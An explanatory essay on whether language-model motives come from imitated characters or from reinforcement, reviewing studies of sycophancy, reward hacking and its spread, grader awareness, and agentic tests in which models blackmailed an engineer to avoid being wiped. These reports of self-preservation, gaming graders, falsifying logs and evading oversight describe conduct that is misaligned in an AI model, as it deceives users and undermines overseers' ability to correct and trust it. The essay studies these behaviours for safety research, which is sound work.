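$$p(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, \text{character})\; p(\text{character})$$

Suppose the model gives 80% probability to a candid editor and 20% to a flatterer. A user asks for an opinion on a weak story, and the training answer is lavish praise. If the editor would give that answer 5% of the time and the flatterer 90%, multiplying gives 0.04 and 0.18, so the flatterer's probability rises to 0.18/0.22, or 82%. The model should then also flatter people about other things, such as their business plans. But if the user had asked for a gushing blurb for the back cover, both characters would have written one, and the flatterer would stay at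 20%.

In experiments, models trained to write insecure code without being asked went on to express a wish to harm people, but models whose training prompts asked for insecure code did not. A change of character explains the first result, but a narrow habit of writing bad code does not. Developers now deliberately use the second finding in a technique called inoculation prompting.

The view predicts that a model inherits its motives from the text it imitates. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the Assistant may be a patchwork of fragments from many speakers and may value things that nobody intended. Pretraining data also contains fictional robots and the output of earlier chatbots, so not all of these speakers are people.

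There is also evidence from inside the networks. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait. Vectors taken from early in pretraining still pushed the fully post-trained model towards the trait. The paper concludes that post-training only strengthens or weakens existing traits, with most of the weakening at the DPO stage. That is a little too strong, because an old direction that still works doesn't show that training added no new ones. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a small share of features, under 1% in one setting, specific to post-trained models.

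### Is anyone behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. One extreme view is that the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and every goal belongs to a character it runs. The opposite view is that the network has its own alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves those goals.

A possibility between these two is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching characters. If developers reward long conversations, for example, the model might learn to change from a cheerful storyteller to a gloomy one whenever the user's replies get shorter. Each storyteller could be entirely sincere, and the system as a whole would still pursue engagement.

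Marks and colleagues ran an experiment that gave a result a pure simulator wouldn't produce. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decided Claude Sonnet 4.5's task, with heads meaning a harmless probability problem and tails meaning a script for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the post-trained model favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near even. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

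### How much comes from imitation, and how much from reinforcement?

The best argument that a model's motivations come from imitation compares how much each kind of training teaches. Imitation corrects the model at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per answer. Suppose a problem has a single correct answer ten tokens long, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An untrained model guessing at random would succeed once in $10^{50}$ tries. If imitation during pretraining raises this to one in 100, it has doubled the chance of success about 159 times. Reinforcement learning that then raises it to 90% doubles it only about six and a half more times. On this account, nearly everything a model can do comes from imitation, and presumably so do its ways of pursuing goals.

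Marks and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning would build on what is there because adapting a character that already pursues goals is easier than creating a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into the bat's wing and the whale's flipper. They report that reinforcement learning grew a great deal during 2025 without making the persona model a noticeably worse guide to how assistants behave, though this is their impression and not a measurement.

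The other side replies that specifying a goal takes little information. An honest accountant and an embezzler know the same bookkeeping, and the difference between them may come down to a few bits. The six and a half doublings could therefore determine how the rest is used. Reward can also create goal-directed behaviour without a human character to inherit it from, as it did in programs that learned to pursue winning at chess and Go only through self-play.

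Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, have the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning changes what a model responds to. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and fine-tuned each on invented documents. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others said the reverse. The researchers then gave the models a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

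| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The honesty of the copy from late in training depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. On coding tasks too, the model's tendency to side with the grader mostly grew during training, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed relatively little. This fits the argument for expecting reward-seeking, because attending to the grader helps earn reward in almost every task. However, the size of the trend varied between tests, and the model had not yet had the training meant to make it honest.

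The result also doesn't show that the motive is new. Human text describes many students who study only what will be on the exam, and reinforcement learning may have made the Assistant a similar character. In *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), models trained with verifiable rewards responded less to persona prompts than models trained by SFT or on another model's outputs. This finding is ambiguous in the same way, because the reward may have made characters matter less or fixed one character more firmly.

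The two accounts are therefore easier to combine than the dispute makes it seem. Pretraining could supply most of the candidate motives, and reinforcement could determine which of them grow. There is still disagreement about whether long enough reinforcement produces motives that no person in the training data had. The argument from information has little bearing on this question, because it concerns where a model's knowledge came from, not where its motives came from.

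### What each view predicts

| Objective | Training as selection | Choosing a character |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Whatever helps to predict text, with no direct pressure towards outcomes | The motives of the people and characters imitated |
| Human preference | Drives that win approval, possibly a drive for approval itself | The kind of person who would give the answers that raters chose |
| Checkable tasks | Drives that pass the check, and attention to the grader | A diligent problem-solver, or a cheat if cheating passes |

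In pretraining, a model's predictions don't change the next token of the document, so training doesn't reward patterns that aim to affect the world. On the selection view, imitation alone should therefore produce few goals. On the persona view, a model should simulate goals from the start, and SFT should pass on more than style. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. By the same logic, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on one novelist's books should pick up some of that novelist's opinions and concerns as well as the voice.

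Both views predict that models trained on human preference will flatter people and that models trained on checkable tasks will sometimes cheat, so finding either behaviour doesn't favour one view over the other. The views differ on how far the behaviour spreads. Suppose a model learns to write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. If it has learned a narrow drive, the cheating should stay within coding. If it seeks reward, it should cheat wherever it expects to get away with it and nowhere else. If it has taken on the character of a cheat, it might also lie about having read a user's manuscript, where lying brings no reward.

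### Curiosity and care for the work

Many writers describe revising sentences even when no reader will notice the change. A model that imitated these writers could learn that habit as well as their prose, so on the persona view we should expect it to have some care for the work itself and some curiosity.

On the selection view, what happens to a habit in training depends on how it affects the score. If polishing a story detail the reader never sees has no effect on the score, training neither strengthens nor weakens the habit, and it may survive from pretraining. If polishing makes the answer longer and the reward penalises length, training will weaken the habit. Training does reinforce care that improves the visible story, but during training that care can't be told apart from aiming for a high score. Curiosity should last while exploring still leads to better answers and fade once the model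 has one that works, unless developers add a reward for novelty.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models choose their own goals. In a computer game, 175 people could try to brew any of six potions by guessing the ingredients and their order. After a short practice, they chose their own goal on each of 144 turns. They got nothing extra for learning the recipes and didn't know that a test on all six would follow. Five language models played a text version 50 times each.

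People spread their choices almost evenly over the potions, with an average entropy of 1.67, equivalent to about 5.3 equally common goals out of six. They succeeded on 40% of turns and got 64% right in the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because they had mostly repeated a potion they already knew how to make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Unlike these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro explored and learned nearly every recipe.

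This counts against the simple idea that models inherit human curiosity from human text. Telling two of the models to act like the students in the original experiment made little difference. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, didn't match people either, so further training to imitate people doesn't guarantee curiosity. Training that rewards success would be expected to make models repeat known successes, but the experiment included no base models and no copies from different stages of training, so its results don't establish that reinforcement was responsible. Gemini's results also show that post-training doesn't have to leave a model incurious. GPT-5 played with its reasoning set to the minimum, and the gap between its game and test results narrowed when the researchers had it think step by step.

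Models show something that looks like interest in particular tasks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and that higher ratings went with more effort and better performance. The paper does not establish which stage of training is responsible, but it suggests that models learn about human motivation mainly from human writing, while instruction-tuning and alignment training shape how closely they match people's expectations of a language model's own motivation.

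## What do experiments show about the motivations each objective leaves?

The selection and persona views differ on how far a trained behaviour spreads, so the most useful experiments train a model in one kind of situation and test it in another. Researchers have run such experiments with models trained on imitation, human preference and checkable tasks, though mostly using ethical dilemmas, factual questions and code.

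### Imitating reasons

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved alarmingly in tests set in fictional workplaces. In one, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train the models not to behave this way.

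Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists temptations similar to those in the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misconduct on these tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then had a model write the answers under an extra instruction, such as to weigh an AI agent's role in the world carefully, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts still did the right thing but more often explained why, and training on them reduced the misconduct rate to about 3%.

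The researchers then moved the dilemma from the assistant to the user, who asks for advice about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dramas.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dramas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
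| Similar dramas, right action with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar dramas with reasons, more of them | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

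Training on the dramas lowered misconduct in tests that resembled them but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of those audits. Anthropic had used similar dramas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dramas.

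Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing what a model expects AIs to be like. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which AIs behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation and narrated its reasons and feelings. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo the effect. A long run on coding rewards would be a harder test.

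These results fit the persona view. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's usual safety training, which consisted mostly of chats, did not fully cover agents working on their own, so the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories do. In a related sabotage test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Examples that include a character's reasons seem to reveal more about the character than examples that show only its choices, since a character may refuse blackmail from conscience or from fear of being caught.

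The experiments don't show what the stories needed to contain. The researchers gave many of the characters good "mental health", such as an ability to set boundaries, but acknowledge that any stories of kind AIs might have worked. The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character.

Part of the improvement could also come from models recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that misconduct in automated audits, including deception and help with misuse, rose moderately when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. This is only tentative evidence, because suppressing unrelated representations mostly had a smaller effect in the same direction, and all the interventions damaged the model's output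 to some degree. The models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments were pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they can't have read about it in pretraining, but they might still have noticed that the scenario was contrived.

### How a slight bias becomes a habit of agreeing

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false, often increases after preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the increase to the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward.

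Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model agrees with a false belief before preference training, and $p_0$ the probability that it corrects the user. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty, training changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p_1 m_1 + p_0 m_0}$$

The sign depends only on whether $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

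Suppose a user writing a lighthouse story set in 1750 believes the keeper could have switched on an electric lamp. Before preference training, the model agrees 20% of the time. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time, perhaps because it feels more supportive. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of 0.2. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal model agrees 23% of the time. With a weight of 0.1 it agrees 65% of the time, and with 0.02 almost always.

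Raters who reward agreement teach a model to agree with whatever the user believes, so balancing the data between the two sides of a debate doesn't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident in its own knowledge can shift only a little, because $p_1 p_0$ is close to zero. This protection weakens as the penalty weight falls. If the model had agreed about the lamp only 0.1% of the time, training would raise that to 0.7% at a penalty weight of 0.1, but to 96% at 0.02.

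They also show that raters can prefer most agreeing answers to corrections and still give agreement a lower average reward, if they strongly reject a few agreeing answers. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 55% of their comparisons, and the tenth, a gushing one, wins only 5%. The average reward for agreement is then slightly below that for correction, and very light training makes the model agree less. With a penalty weight of 0.1, however, training almost eliminates the gushing answers and makes the other agreeing answers much more common, so agreement rises from 20% to 63%.

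Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had an ordinary fine-tuned model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The questions had been sorted using another model's answers, so the sorting predicted the behaviour of a model it wasn't based on. A version of the fine-tuned model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the original.

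This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies a bias already present in a reward model. It is weaker evidence about the raters, because the researchers did not collect human choices for these answers. To link the bias to raters, they rely on their proofs and on an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. The reward models also favoured the correction on most of the questions.

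A model that agrees with users might do so to win their approval, or it might only have learned to confirm whatever they assert. If a user said that she hated flattery, a model seeking approval would start disagreeing with her, while one that had only learned to confirm assertions would keep agreeing. Shapira and colleagues did not test for this difference.

Their proposed remedy targets only the behaviour. It subtracts just enough from the reward to keep agreement with false beliefs at its original level. In the example with a penalty weight of 0.1, that amount is 0.2, equal to the raters' bias. They haven't trained a model this way. If a model aims at approval, it could still seek it in other ways, such as praising the user's dialogue.

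### How far learned cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else changes when a model learns to pass a check without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that learning to cheat openly also increases misbehaviour on requests unlike those in training. They add that inoculation prompting can partly prevent this.

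*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a post, reports a similar effect in a separate experiment. After fine-tuning on tasks where cheating did minor harm, the rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. After fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight, the rate on tasks where the model had to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. Cheating generalised more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

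The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for a habit to carry over from one to another. The models also learned to cheat by imitating examples, so the experiment shows what a model does once it has learned to cheat but doesn't test whether coding rewards teach it to cheat.

Højmark and colleagues' invented documents can also test whether a model that cheats has started to aim for what the grader rewards. One copy of the model learns from the documents that the grader rewards Python list comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies write list comprehensions measures how far the model follows the grader.

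The experiment needs the grader and users to have conflicting preferences. In early tests, models that learned only one party's preference often inferred that others shared it, so a shift towards comprehensions could have meant that the model was trying to please its users.

The researchers teach the preference through training because a capable model may see through a prompt that states it. One model that saw through such a prompt decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

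Højmark and colleagues then applied it to two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one of which others had trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the cheating one. The cheating version followed the grader even on a harmless choice of style, so it had learned something broader than a trick for passing tests. This is better evidence for reward-seeking than for the model having taken on a cheat's character, since a cheat would have no special reason to care which kind of loop a grader likes.

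Long training on checkable tasks doesn't always lead to broad misconduct. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported on the capabilities training o3 received before any safety training. Successful cheating stayed very rare, and the model gave no misaligned answers when they ran some of the tests from Anthropic's November study. One would expect this if the spread of misconduct depends on learning to cheat. The same model still behaved badly in other tests. Late in that training, in a test that strongly pushed it to falsify a log, it did so or misbehaved in some other way 95.2% of the time.

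### Thinking about the grader

OpenAI's researchers also read o3's written reasoning and found that the model wrote more and more about how someone might score or monitor its answer. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 remarked that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also searched more often for a grading program. Reasoning about oversight grew even in tests where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase.

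Later safety training had mixed effects. Between the late copy and the released model, reasoning about reward fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of answers on an impossible coding task. On the log test it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing the old ones down. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes them as saying that such reasoning increased again when they continued capabilities training on models that had already had safety training, though they had not studied this in depth.

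Models sometimes reason about graders without writing it down. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from Claude Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning and recorded the network's internal activity at 50 random points in each. A tool translated this activity into short descriptions, and a Claude model judged whether each description was about a grader. In around 5% of episodes, the activity suggested awareness of a grader although the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model didn't write about it. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

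Both figures are uncertain. Fifty points are a small part of an episode, so the true rate of awareness may be higher, but Anthropic doesn't fully trust the classifier. The 5% is an average over training, so it may not describe the finished model. Anthropic also found written examples from early in training. In one, the model was asked to schedule a social media post and worked out which words a grader would probably look for, although nobody had mentioned a grader. Anthropic saw no clear cases like this in the final model.

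A model can notice a grader without working for it. A more telling result comes from Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, as summarised by Højmark and colleagues. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation was evidently helping it to score.

### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

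A toy model shows how attention to the grader could spread even if it starts out rare. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task and succeeds in a fraction $s_g$ of them. In its other attempts it relies on ordinary skill and succeeds in a fraction $s_o$. Its average reward is

$$R = p\,s_g + (1-p)\,s_o$$

If training follows the gradient of this reward, the log-odds of $p$ grow at the rate $p(1-p)(s_g - s_o)$, and the log-odds of $s_o$ grow at the rate $(1-p)\,s_o(1-s_o)$.

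Suppose the share $p$ of attempts that consider the grader starts at 1%, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. With only one kind of task, the ordinary skill improves quickly because 99% of the attempts train it. By the time the other attempts also succeed 60% of the time, $p$ has risen to only about 1.003%, and considering the grader no longer gives an advantage.

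Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task. Thinking about the grader is useful in all of them and transfers completely between them, while ordinary skill has to be learned separately for each. The push on $p$ is then 1,000 times as strong, and more than half of the attempts involve thinking about the grader before the ordinary success rate reaches 43%.

The result depends on that difference in transfer. If ordinary skills carried over just as well, all the rates would be 1,000 times higher and $p$ would again barely change. Many ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, do transfer. Real attempts also don't divide neatly into two types, and ordinary skill would probably also help the attempts that consider the grader. The toy model identifies the quantities to measure, but it can't predict what a particular company's training will do.

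### Cheating rates of finished models

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares how often AI agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
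| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be noise, so developers' choices clearly matter. Small differences mean less, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 equally weighted scenarios and never in the others would score 4%.

The tracker can't show which choices made the difference, because all these models went through imitation, preference training and checkable rewards in proportions their developers don't fully publish. A low cheating rate could come from better-designed checks, from safety training, or from a model detecting that it is being tested. The tracker also doesn't show that a company's models have a stable character. Højmark and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a higher cheating rate in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol,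 than in any other public model it had tested with one of its standard set-ups.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Both companies are near the top of Gray Swan's ranking, so a low rate in that ranking doesn't guarantee good conduct on other tasks.

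### An experiment on creative work

None of these experiments trained a model on creative work and then looked for curiosity, playfulness or eagerness to please. Kutasov and colleagues came closest by training on stories, but they chose stories that showed AIs behaving well, and they measured misconduct. Molinaro and colleagues used a potion game to measure curiosity, but only in finished models whose training combined several objectives.

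A direct test would start from one open base model, lightly fine-tuned on varied data so that every copy can converse. One copy would then learn to imitate stories by many human writers. Another would train with a reward model built from readers' choices between stories, and a third with automated checks of whether its stories met requests such as word limits. Three more copies would get the same kinds of training on summaries of technical manuals. Comparing the two sets would show whether an effect comes from the creative material or from the training signal. Each copy would need several training runs, and researchers would also have to test the starting model.

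The tests should avoid anything the copies had practised:

- **Curiosity:** Each copy plays the potion game with nothing to gain from learning new recipes. The researchers count how often it tries potions that it can't yet make.
- **Playfulness:** The copy writes a notice that a lighthouse is closed on Mondays, once with no further guidance and once for visitors who need plain language. A joke in the first notice could be play, but jokes in both would look more like a tic.
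- **Eagerness to please:** The copy reviews the same weak story twice, once when the user claims to have written it and once when the user says that a stranger did. The difference between the two verdicts measures flattery.

Højmark and colleagues' method could then distinguish models that try to please readers from models that try to please graders. The researchers would make two versions of each copy. They would train one on invented documents in which graders reward warm endings and readers prefer bleak ones, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. If a copy trained on readers' choices wrote warm endings 70% of the time after the first set of documents and 20% after the second, it would be following the grader. The opposite pattern would suggest that it was writing for its readers.

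If flattery rose equally in the copy trained on preferences between stories and the copy trained on preferences between summaries, the likely cause would be the ratings rather than the creative material. If curiosity rose only in the copy that imitated stories, that would be the first good evidence that a model can learn a writer's interests along with the prose.

The documents could distort the result by making endings more prominent in the model's writing. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar effect in the copy of o3 from early in reinforcement learning, where both sets of documents about honesty reduced promise-breaking, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. Comparing opposite versions of the documents removes most of this effect. Size is a harder problem, because a model with 7 billion weights may have learned too little about its own training to work out what a grader rewards.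 Finding no reward-seeking in it would therefore not rule it out in a much larger model trained on the same stories.
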